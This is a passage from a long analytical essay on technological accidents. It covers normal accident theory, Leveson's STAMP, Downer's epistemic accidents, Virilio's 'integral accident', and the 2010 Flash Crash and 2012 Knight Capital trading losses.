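Another of Sagan's cases concerns Thule, the site of the moonrise alarm. The air force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby to check that the base still existed, because an attack might destroy the radar there before it could send a warning. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. Had the plane hit the radar, or had a bomb produced a nuclear explosion, the aircraft meant to prevent a mistake about Thule could have caused one, because commanders far away would have seen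 the signs that were supposed to mean war.

Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability account inadequate, and he welcomes two additions to his own theory. The first is that people in high-reliability organisations have limited time and attention, so they misread unfamiliar events. The second is that groups within these organisations have their own interests, so units hide embarrassing incidents and draw convenient lessons. Both make it harder to learn from accidents, the ability high-reliability researchers rely on most.

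But as Leveson and colleagues observe, one can read the same record either as a series of lucky escapes or as proof that the defences held. In 1979, for example, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. We cannot tell from a list of near misses which reading is right without estimating how many more things had to go wrong each time to cause a catastrophe. Sagan did show that the clean record was not evidence that dangerous failures had been absent.

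### Accidents as lost control

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides argued with badly defined terms. Perrow placed whole industries on his chart by judgement, without measuring complexity or coupling. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he conceded that he might have relied partly on a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he did rely on accident frequency, the chart cannot explain those accidents.

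Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow's chart puts some industries in the wrong place. Spacecraft appear in the dangerous corner, though their designers favour loose coupling. Airliners are there too, despite a remarkably low accident rate, while mining, lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. The comparison with mining is not quite fair to Perrow, who was predicting only accidents from unforeseen interactions and attributes most mining deaths to the failure of single components. Leveson and colleagues also count refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which is in a safe part of the chart, although Perrow lists chemical plants separately, in the dangerous corner. They are right on the more basic point that two nuclear plants can differ greatly in complexity, so one has to measure each design rather than the industry as a whole.

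They also argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced a brief signal. Engineers expected this signal, but nobody had told the programmers about it. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines. The lander crashed even though its legs and software had both worked as designed. Neither more reliable parts nor a second copy of the program would have prevented the crash.

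Leveson's alternative, published in 2004 as STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. Every system must stay within certain limits; a reactor's core, for example, must stay under water. Operators, managers, regulators and automatic controllers act to enforce these limits, each using a model of the system's state and updating it from feedback. An accident happens when their actions fail to keep the system within its limits, often because a model no longer matches the system's actual state. An analyst therefore examines what would happen if each control action came too early, too late or not at all.

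On this account, the operators at Three Mile Island lost control because their feedback was poor. The light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, and no gauge showed the water level over the core. Better feedback would be a fairly cheap remedy and would not require abandoning nuclear power. But the method cannot guarantee that the analysts have thought of every limit and every signal; someone had to realise, for example, that the lander's legs would produce a false signal.

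### Reasonable beliefs that turn out wrong

The sociologist John Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable, but his reason has little to do with complexity. *737-Cabriolet* (2011) describes epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but false.

Downer's main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Engineers had believed that a crack in the aircraft's skin would grow until it met a reinforcing strap, then turn and open a small flap, letting the air out harmlessly. Instead, many tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets joined up at once. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made nearly 90,000 flights, many of them short hops through salty air. Tests had supported the engineers' belief, but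 every test differs from real use in many ways, and even careful engineers will sometimes misjudge which differences matter.

A metal skin is about as simple as a part can be, so the chart gives no reason to expect this accident. It is less clear whether the accident was unavoidable. Federal investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for not finding the damage, and more thorough inspectors might have found it without knowing how the cracks would behave.

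The two kinds of accident also differ in what people can learn from them. The coincidence at Three Mile Island is unlikely to happen again, so preventing that exact sequence achieves little. The Aloha accident exposed a false belief about every aircraft of similar construction, and airlines could act on it. Downer builds on this in *Rational Accidents* (2024) to explain why airliners are so reliable. Regulators expect critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this by testing. According to Downer, the reliability comes from decades of service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, the aircraft fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators study the crashes until few false beliefs remain.

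This also explains why reactors cannot simply follow the example of airliners. There are only a few hundred reactors, of many designs, and a long series of meltdowns would be an unacceptable way to learn. Software has plenty of users to learn from, but much of a program's good record may come from versions its makers have since replaced.

### Blaming development

These theories mainly concern how a system is built and how people run it. Ding looks further back, at how armed forces buy software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and the people who will use it see it only at the end, when changes are too expensive. Ding argues that many military accidents come from predictable problems that users could have pointed out years earlier.

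In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer on for so long. The failure therefore had a known technical cause and did not stem from the unit's culture.

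The warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's own data showed it climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had served on warships with earlier versions of the system and had fought for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His superiors refused, so the crew had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper.

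Perrow's theory is relevant here too. The system may have given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing, so the crew asked about one plane and got information about the other. Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen a problem with reassigned numbers and added an alert.

In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died. The crew was confused about which station controlled the steering and the propellers. The captain preferred to run the navigation system in backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automatic functions. This workaround made the accident more likely, although high-reliability researchers praise experienced people who work around official procedure. In a later navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred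 mechanical controls to touch screens.

Ding contrasts this with the 2021 Kabul airlift. An air force team had developed the planning software in short cycles, with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

The three accidents are good evidence that development matters, but the comparison with Kabul is weak. It covers one 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that a mistake there would have had different consequences from a mistake with a missile. Ding also does not present the theory as a full replacement for Perrow's. A poor development process may be the reason a system is so complex and tightly coupled.

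### What would refute "inevitable"?

If a plant has a chance *p* of a serious accident each year, independently of other years, its chance of going *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. For any *p* above zero, this shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. If "inevitable" means only this, no accident rate could count against the claim that accidents are inevitable. An accident would be inevitable even at a plant with a yearly risk of one in a million, though it might take several hundred thousand years.

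Perrow clearly meant something stronger, that trying harder cannot make the risk acceptably small. But he gave no figure for that risk, and the technologies that worried him most had too short a record to estimate one. According to the *Book Review*, the world had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, fewer than 35 of them from reactors of that size. If large reactors had one serious accident per thousand reactor-years, there would be a 97% chance of seeing none in 35 reactor-years. As a rule of thumb, *T* reactor-years without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*T*. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

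The most famous disasters also provide few confirmed cases for Perrow's theory. Perrow himself classes Challenger, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as avoidable, because people made large mistakes in each. He also says that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers had separate routes and firm rules about distance. If engineers can move a system out of the complex, tightly coupled category, its accidents were inevitable only under the old design. And if observers decide that it has moved because it now has few accidents, no safety record could disprove the theory.

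When Perrow did predict a rate of accidents, he was too pessimistic. In 2001 he wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month. Traffic grew a great deal, but in 2017 no passengers died in commercial passenger jet crashes. He had expected most of those accidents to be preventable, so his mistake does not refute the theory, but it suggests that he underestimated how much prevention could achieve.

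A falsifiable version of normal accident theory would predict that more complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents from unforeseen interactions. To test it, researchers would score both properties from each plant's design, without knowing its accident record, and compare plants with similar hazards over the same amount of operation. Perrow cites a 1999 study of oil refineries by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties and supported his theory. However, the study concerns how often accidents happen in one industry, not whether anyone could reduce them to an acceptable level.

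The year 2000 tested the theory by accident on a much larger scale. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that computers would fail together at midnight and bring each other down. Perrow thinks the huge repair effort probably prevented a worldwide normal accident, so the lack of one proves little by itself. But some cash machines, card systems and power plants did fail, and those failures did not spread. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one part of the financial markets, better than the loose connections between them. Researchers have since applied it to automated trading and to AI, where the boundaries between systems are harder to identify.

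## Paul Virilio's theory of the accident, 1977 to 2007

Unlike Perrow, the French writer Paul Virilio (1932–2018) thought that global communication was connecting the world so closely that one accident could soon happen everywhere. Virilio lived through the bombing of Nantes as a child, later photographed hundreds of German bunkers on the French coast, and ran a school of architecture in Paris. His main subject was speed, and he developed his theory of the accident from his writing on war, without studying control rooms or compiling accident rates.

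### The ship and the shipwreck

Virilio's best-known claim appears in *Politics of the Very Worst*, a 1996 conversation with the journalist Philippe Petit: "When you invent the ship, you also invent the shipwreck." Likewise, the aeroplane brought the plane crash and electricity brought electrocution. The first railway made derailments possible, and the danger comes from the same features that make a train useful, since a heavy vehicle running fast on a narrow track is both efficient and hard to stop. Virilio concludes that the accident belongs to the technology and shows what the technology is. He calls the failure that arrives with an invention its original accident, the term that gives *The Original Accident* (published in French in 2005 and in English in 2007) its title.

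Aristotle ranked substance, which is what a thing is in itself, above accident. In *Pure War*, a book of conversations first published in 1983, Virilio (2008) says technology is reversing this order, so that "the accident is becoming necessary and substance relative and contingent". He wants people to think of the object and its accident together.

Virilio's argument supports only the claim that accidents are always possible. Every ship can sink, and perhaps nothing unsinkable would count as a ship. But it doesn't follow that any particular ship will sink, and most are eventually scrapped. So the possibility of a wreck is necessary, but each actual wreck is contingent. Virilio moves from the possibility to the event, helped by the word "accident", which can mean either a property or an event. Yuk Hui's *Algorithmic Catastrophe* also starts from the original accident, but separates kinds of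 contingency that Virilio leaves together. *Inventing the Shipwreck*, in Real Life, reads him more mildly, as saying that some planes will crash, though no particular plane has to. That is true of any large fleet, but how many crash depends on how people build and fly them.

Virilio did not always treat accidents as inevitable. Soon after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, he blamed NASA's complacency and its absurdly low estimate of the risk, which implies that a more careful agency might have avoided the disaster. In the same article, he said it was more surprising that the shuttle had ever left the ground than that it had exploded, because it combined a sophisticated spacecraft with boosters not very different from wartime V2 rockets and an enormous tank of liquid hydrogen.

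Weapons fit the reversal best. An army wants the destruction and treats the gun or missile that delivers it as a burden to be made smaller and lighter. Here the disaster is the purpose and the object is secondary, but it is odd to call an intended disaster an accident.

### Speed and the time to respond

A technology's original accident can be slow and local. Virilio relies on an older argument about speed to explain why accidents should become harder to stop. In *Speed and Politics* (1977), he borrows an example from the British general J. F. C. Fuller: a soldier could see a javelin coming and raise a shield, but nobody can parry a bullet.

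Nuclear missiles put heads of state in the soldier's position of having little time to decide. Virilio writes that in 1962 each superpower had fifteen minutes' warning of an attack, and that Soviet missiles in Cuba would have cut the American warning to thirty seconds. By 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for satellite weapons. Virilio therefore reads that year's arms treaty more as an attempt to keep humans in charge of the decision than as a limit on the number of weapons. If the warning fell below a minute, a president would have no time to reflect, only a computer could respond, and a few programs would decide whether to go to war.

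Virilio gives no source for these figures, and thirty seconds cannot be a flight time, since a missile from Cuba would have needed several minutes to reach Washington. But his argument requires only that people need time to notice a harm, understand it and act before it is complete. Wiener had made the same point about fast machines, and Perrow's tight coupling describes the same shortage of time inside a plant. Virilio adds that an arms race makes the shortage worse, because each side has to match the other's speed even if that leaves it less time to think. This is the reasoning behind his rule that "the more speed increases, the faster freedom decreases".

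Virilio quotes with approval Andrew Stratton's remark that automation moves human error from the operation of a machine to its design, rather than abolishing it. An automatic landing may well be safer than one by a pilot, but it leaves the pilot less time to step in if the designers have made a mistake.

Virilio's rule does not account for the fact that responses can get faster too. Speed is dangerous when the harm gets faster but the response does not. A telegraph message travels faster than a train, so the telegraph gave railwaymen more time to prevent a collision. The Cuban crisis led to the hot line between Washington and Moscow, which Virilio himself mentions.

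In the 1996 conversation, which Featherstone quotes at length in *Speed and Violence*, Virilio even says that technologies develop only when people analyse and overcome their accidents. His examples are the railway block system, which keeps two trains out of the same stretch of track, and the SOS signal. His history is unreliable. He says engineers invented the block system in Brussels in 1880, decades after British railways began to use it, and he dates SOS to after the loss of the *Titanic*, whose own operators sent it. But his general point is sound, and it makes his theory much less gloomy than the slogan about the shipwreck.

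### The integral accident

Older accidents were local, such as a train derailment in Paris or Berlin that people elsewhere read about. Virilio argues that electronic communication has now reached the speed of electromagnetic waves, the highest speed possible, so an event in one place can immediately affect every other place. This creates the risk of a global accident that would affect at least most of the people who use these technologies, and possibly the whole planet. He saw the stock market crash of October 1987 as a possible first symptom of such an accident, which he later named the integral accident.

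He describes it in two ways, however. In the conversations of the 1990s, the accident happens to the whole world simultaneously. *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006), written for a 2002 exhibition, describes an accident that includes many other incidents and disasters through a chain reaction. The first description corresponds roughly to common-cause failure and the second to cascading failure, which call for different defences. Virilio does not choose between the two descriptions.

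Either one also requires more than a fast signal. Something at the receiving end has to act on the signal without waiting for a person, or many places have to depend on the same source. A pulse of light in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the world, but radio was already that fast in 1920 and no global accident followed. Live television pictures of a disaster likewise reach a billion screens at once without causing any of them to fail.

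Virilio tends to pass over the difference between watching an event together and suffering a failure together. He counted the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an accident of the new kind largely because the whole world watched them live, and he wrote of a "synchronization of emotions" among viewers. In some systems a shared emotion can do the damage, since frightened investors who see the same news may all sell. But the attacks destroyed buildings in particular places, even though people everywhere saw them.

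### A museum of accidents

Virilio's April 1986 article *The Museum of Accidents*, which has the same title as the later text, responded to the opening of a large science museum at La Villette in Paris. Such museums show machines that work, but Virilio argued that scientists learn from refuted theories and failed experiments, so a museum that hides failure misrepresents science as well as its dangers. He proposed a museum that would display breakdowns, on the principle of "exposing the accident in order not to be exposed to it".

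Virilio wanted visitors to his proposed museum of accidents to watch failures unfold through high-speed photography and computer images. He thought a hall of wreckage would only feed morbid curiosity. His model was the simulator, in which engineers and operators encounter rare failures before they happen in reality. He thought simulators refuted Aristotle's view that there can be no science of accidents.

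A failure reproduced in a simulator is probably not an accident in Aristotle's sense, because engineers can repeat it at will under known conditions, and he excluded regular effects from the accidental. Simulators also leave out whatever their makers did not think of, such as the moonrise that radar in Greenland mistook for a missile attack in 1960. They are still worth using because they make surprising failures familiar, as they do for pilots in training.

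The 1986 article ends with a worried joke that the museum already exists in the form of television. By 2002 Virilio thought that television's endless repetition of disasters blinded viewers about as effectively as Soviet censorship, which had reported almost none. A museum would have to slow the images down and explain them. The exhibition, *Ce qui arrive*, ran at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003 and consisted of hundreds of photographs, films, webcam pictures and videos. It was quite different from a laboratory for engineers. The closest thing to Virilio's original plan may be the public reports of air accident investigators, which have no museum displays but do change how people build aircraft.

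### Three claims and the safety of flying

Readers of Virilio often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Every technology has its own kind of failure.
- More powerful technology fails worse.
- Networked technology fails everywhere at once.

The claim that every technology has its own kind of failure is close to true by definition, because a car crash requires a car. It is still a useful reminder to ask how a technology will fail before it does. But the claim doesn't help predict how often the failure will occur or how much harm it will do, and it leaves out the accidents that an invention prevents. Electric light introduced a risk of electrocution, for example, but it also replaced many open flames that could start fires.

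Virilio's theory predicts that more powerful technology fails worse. Fabbri, a friend of Virilio, states this most plainly in the obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*: "the more performative the invention, the more traumatic the event". Virilio's statistical evidence was a study by the insurer Swiss Re, reported in 2001, in which man-made disasters accounted for 70% of the damage from large catastrophes, after years in which natural disasters had caused more. He calls this proof, but the man-made share also rises in any year with few storms and earthquakes.

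Commercial aviation is a better test, because Virilio constantly used it as an example and the records are good. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a flight was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This measure already accounts for how deadly each crash is, because a crash that kills everyone on board counts for more than one that kills a few.

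The risk fell about 39-fold while aircraft became larger, more automated and far more numerous. Airlines now carry roughly five billion passengers a year. About 14,000 of them would die annually at the 1970s rate, compared with about 365 at the recent rate. Single years vary a good deal. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, and in June 2025 one Air India crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground.

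The claim is false for airliners if "worse" means more expected harm per use, but partly right if it means that the worst possible accident is larger. Two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in March 1977, killing 583 people. A collision between two small propeller aircraft could not have killed that many. But no aviation accident since has killed as many people, although larger airliners have entered service.

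Aviation is a weaker test of Virilio's ideas about speed, because airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s. The exception was Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound and had one fatal crash, in 2000, in fewer than 100,000 flights. That crash rate is far higher than the rate for ordinary jets, but one crash is too little evidence for a general rule.

The improvement came from people analysing accidents and overcoming them, a process that Virilio had described in 1996 and Downer later documented for airliners. Nobody could learn from a series of nuclear wars in this way, so Virilio's pessimism is easier to defend in the case of nuclear war.

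How often networked technology fails is a separate question from whether it fails everywhere at once, as with the hundred firms that share one system. A shared flaw causes an integral accident only if the trigger is shared too. Boeing's 737 MAX airliners all carried control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The others kept flying until regulators grounded them, because the flaw was triggered only when a sensor failed on that particular aircraft.

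### Physics and images

The best-known attack on Virilio came from the physicists Sokal and Bricmont in *Fashionable Nonsense*. They sympathise with many of his political views but accuse him of dressing up ordinary observations in physics he does not understand. Virilio writes, for example, that acceleration and deceleration are what physicists call "positive and negative velocities". This confuses velocity, the rate at which position changes, with acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes. A train moving in a straight line at a steady 300 km/h has a high velocity and no acceleration.

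Elsewhere he gives the "logistic equation" as mass times velocity, which is momentum. The logistic equation, d*x*/d*t* = *λx*(1 − *x*), can describe a population whose growth slows as it approaches a limit. Virilio also describes electrons as travelling at the speed of light, which relativity rules out for anything with mass.

Virilio's defenders reply that he had other aims. "I always write with images," he told Wilson in *Cyberwar, God And Television*, adding that philosophy is part of literature. Fabbri compares his invented words to avant-garde writing and says he deliberately provoked anger with his proposals, including the museum. Dawes (2020) writes in *Paul Virilio and Media Theory* that recent commentators see him as a journalist tracking symptoms, or a detective who reads scattered news reports as clues to wider trends.

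This is a fair defence of his coinages and style, but it does not excuse a false statement about physicists' terminology. It is also limited, because an image can suggest where to look for a danger but cannot show that the danger exists. *Accidentology*, which assesses Virilio's work in light of the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, credits him with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies, but faults him for avoiding evidence and theorising about general conditions that do not exist.

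Most of Virilio's argument does not depend on the physics. The claim that each technology has its own failures never relied on it, and the argument about response time requires only measurements of time. The integral accident requires signals that arrive before people can react, whether they take a tenth of a second or a full second. The aviation record counts against the idea that more powerful technology fails worse, and better physics would not change that.

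Virilio's claim that reaching the speed of light brings about an accident of time itself does fail, because it confuses velocity with acceleration. If communication has already reached its maximum speed, it cannot accelerate, and any later growth in the danger must come from something else, such as how many activities use the same network and how much it does for them without human involvement.

Speed does not explain why so many activities come to share one network. *Accidentology* objects that Virilio wrote a political economy of speed but not of wealth, and so missed how the economic system itself produces accidents. A firm may join a shared system because it is fast, but also because it is cheaper than running its own. If a slow system that everyone uses to save money fails, it can halt their work just as thoroughly as a fast one.

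## The Flash Crash and Knight Capital, 2010 to 2012

Virilio saw the stock market crash of October 1987 as a possible first symptom of an accident that happens everywhere at once. The next candidate, which traders called the Flash Crash, was much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down, fell a further 5 to 6% in under five minutes and soon recovered most of that drop. No news explained either movement. Two years later, a software error cost one firm, Knight Capital, more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

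By 2010 computer programs placed most orders to buy and sell shares. An exchange keeps an order book, which lists standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Somebody who wants to sell immediately takes the best standing offer to buy. Once the offers at that price run out, the next sale happens at a lower price, so the market needs a large supply of standing offers, called liquidity, to absorb a large sale without a sharp fall in price. Much of this supply comes from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs react within thousandths of a second and seldom hold anything for long.

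### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price usually moves slightly before the share prices do. That September, two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline at length.

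At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and standing offers to buy were dwindling. The company used a program that was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

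Under this rule, the program's own selling could raise trading volume, which would then make it sell more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume doubled, it would aim to sell twice as many. Volume can double just because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market. The decline became steep at about 2:41, as high-frequency firms that had bought contracts tried to resell them, largely to one another. According to the joint report, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about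 200.

By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The price had fallen 5.1%, nearly all of it in the last three and a half minutes. The CME's Stop Logic safeguard then automatically halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

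Many individual shares went on falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but CME Group found that orders went to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent within three minutes, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

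UC Santa Cruz (2016) puts the temporary loss in market value at nearly $1 trillion. Most of this was a paper loss that was recovered the same afternoon, but anyone who had sold near the bottom had a real loss. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price, which did not help anyone who had sold at half that price.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to the fund company's order, placed when traders were already nervous. The order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. But the same company had completed a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months without causing a crash. For that earlier sale, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared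 with about 20 minutes for the same number in May. An explanation of the crash therefore has to include how the company carried out the order as well as its size.

According to Fortune (2016), critics widely attacked this explanation, and the exchange contested it. In a letter to the SEC, CME Group maintained that its markets had worked properly and reported that traders had exchanged 5.7 million June E-mini contracts that day, which would make the whole order only 1.3% of the day's trading. But the order was enormous compared with the standing offers to buy, and trading volume is a poor measure of how much a market can absorb when half of it consists of fast firms selling to each other.

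Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but did not cause it. They used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. When only a few offers remain at the best price, high-frequency firms tend to take them just before the price moves, then post new offers at the next price. On a calm day this speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds. In a falling market it uses up the remaining offers to buy faster and makes it costlier for slower firms to keep posting them. The study does not independently confirm the joint report, because the report took its account of the trigger partly from an early version of the paper.

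A third explanation emerged in April 2015, when British police arrested a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, at the request of the United States. He had been spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and kept $170 million to $200 million of sell orders a few steps away from the best price, where they were unlikely to be filled. These orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

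Sarao cancelled these orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The timing counts against the claim that they drove prices down, although buyers might already have withdrawn because of them. The government's claim was fairly modest. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement as saying that Sarao was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in a London jail and cooperated extensively with prosecutors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

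Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the charge against Sarao using order-book data. Over 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they measured how the balance of orders at each price level related to price changes over the next five seconds. Adding 2,400 sell orders where Sarao usually placed them was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. The relationship was not statistically significant when they excluded the day of the crash.

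This is strong evidence that Sarao's orders had little direct effect on prices, but it rests on averages over mostly ordinary days. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs might have looked for imbalances deep in the order book and stopped buying when they found one. They favour the large order as the main cause, but also suggest the market may have been so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. If so, the action that happened to come first would explain very little about the outcome, just as digging explains little about why the man in Aristotle's example found treasure.

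American shares trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep their prices in line. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that this arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, so a large seller in one market had to rely on the buyers in that market alone. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that many arbitrageurs had reached the limit of what their lenders would let them hold.

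These explanations are mostly compatible. The large order supplied the selling, fast traders sped up its effect, and the failure of arbitrage kept other buyers out. The evidence for Sarao's contribution is the weakest. Heavy message traffic alone was not enough to cause the crash, since the CME handled more messages on 9 August 2011, another tense day, without a similar crash.

The five-second pause also may not have ended the fall, although prices turned almost immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system started to label those reports as late. Traders may have come back because they could then tell which prices were out of date. The normal link between Chicago and the stock exchanges did not return until about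 2:55.

### Knight Capital

The cause of Knight Capital's loss is much clearer. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the firm's error step by step.

Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough to fill an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that the function, if it ran, would keep trading after an order had been filled.

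In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. New code would replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, the yes-or-no setting that had switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

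From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled their orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending small orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

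In the 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight made over four million trades for 212 customer orders. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. Knight merged with a rival the following July. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule on the risks of market access.

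The loss resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, but the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight could also have limited the damage without foreseeing any of this. SMARS had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a control would have caught the fault whatever its cause, because no customer order requires unlimited trades. Engineers who cannot predict how a system will fail can often still recognise an impossible result and stop the system.

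Knight suffered most of the harm, and the wider market did not crash. Its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume in 75 stocks and helped move their prices by over 5%, so some other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### Price spikes in under two seconds

Some market disturbances end before anyone could notice them. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched records of American share trading from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about fourteen per trading day.

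They also found that the sizes of events lasting more than about a second followed a different pattern from those of shorter events. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in danger, so they proposed that machines interact only with other machines in events shorter than roughly this. In their model, many trading programs share a small number of strategies, so large groups of them buy or sell together and move the price sharply. They call this an ecology of competing, predatory algorithms.

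The count is useful, but the interpretation goes well beyond it, because the data record prices and not who traded. The crowds of algorithms come from the model. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), attribute most such events to a kind of order that an exchange must fill at once, without waiting for better prices elsewhere. One large order of this kind, which a person could send, can use up all the nearby offers on a single exchange in milliseconds without any interaction between algorithms.

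The definition also includes some fairly ordinary movements. Share prices usually move in steps of at least one cent, so ten steps make at least ten cents, which is more than 0.8% of any share price below $12.50. Johnson and colleagues point out that the events became more common before the financial crisis of 2008, but trading rules, trading speeds and general volatility were all changing in those years. Fourteen events a day across thousands of shares also means that any one share is rarely affected. The study does show that automated markets regularly produce movements too fast for anyone to interrupt.

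### How prudent firms can empty a market

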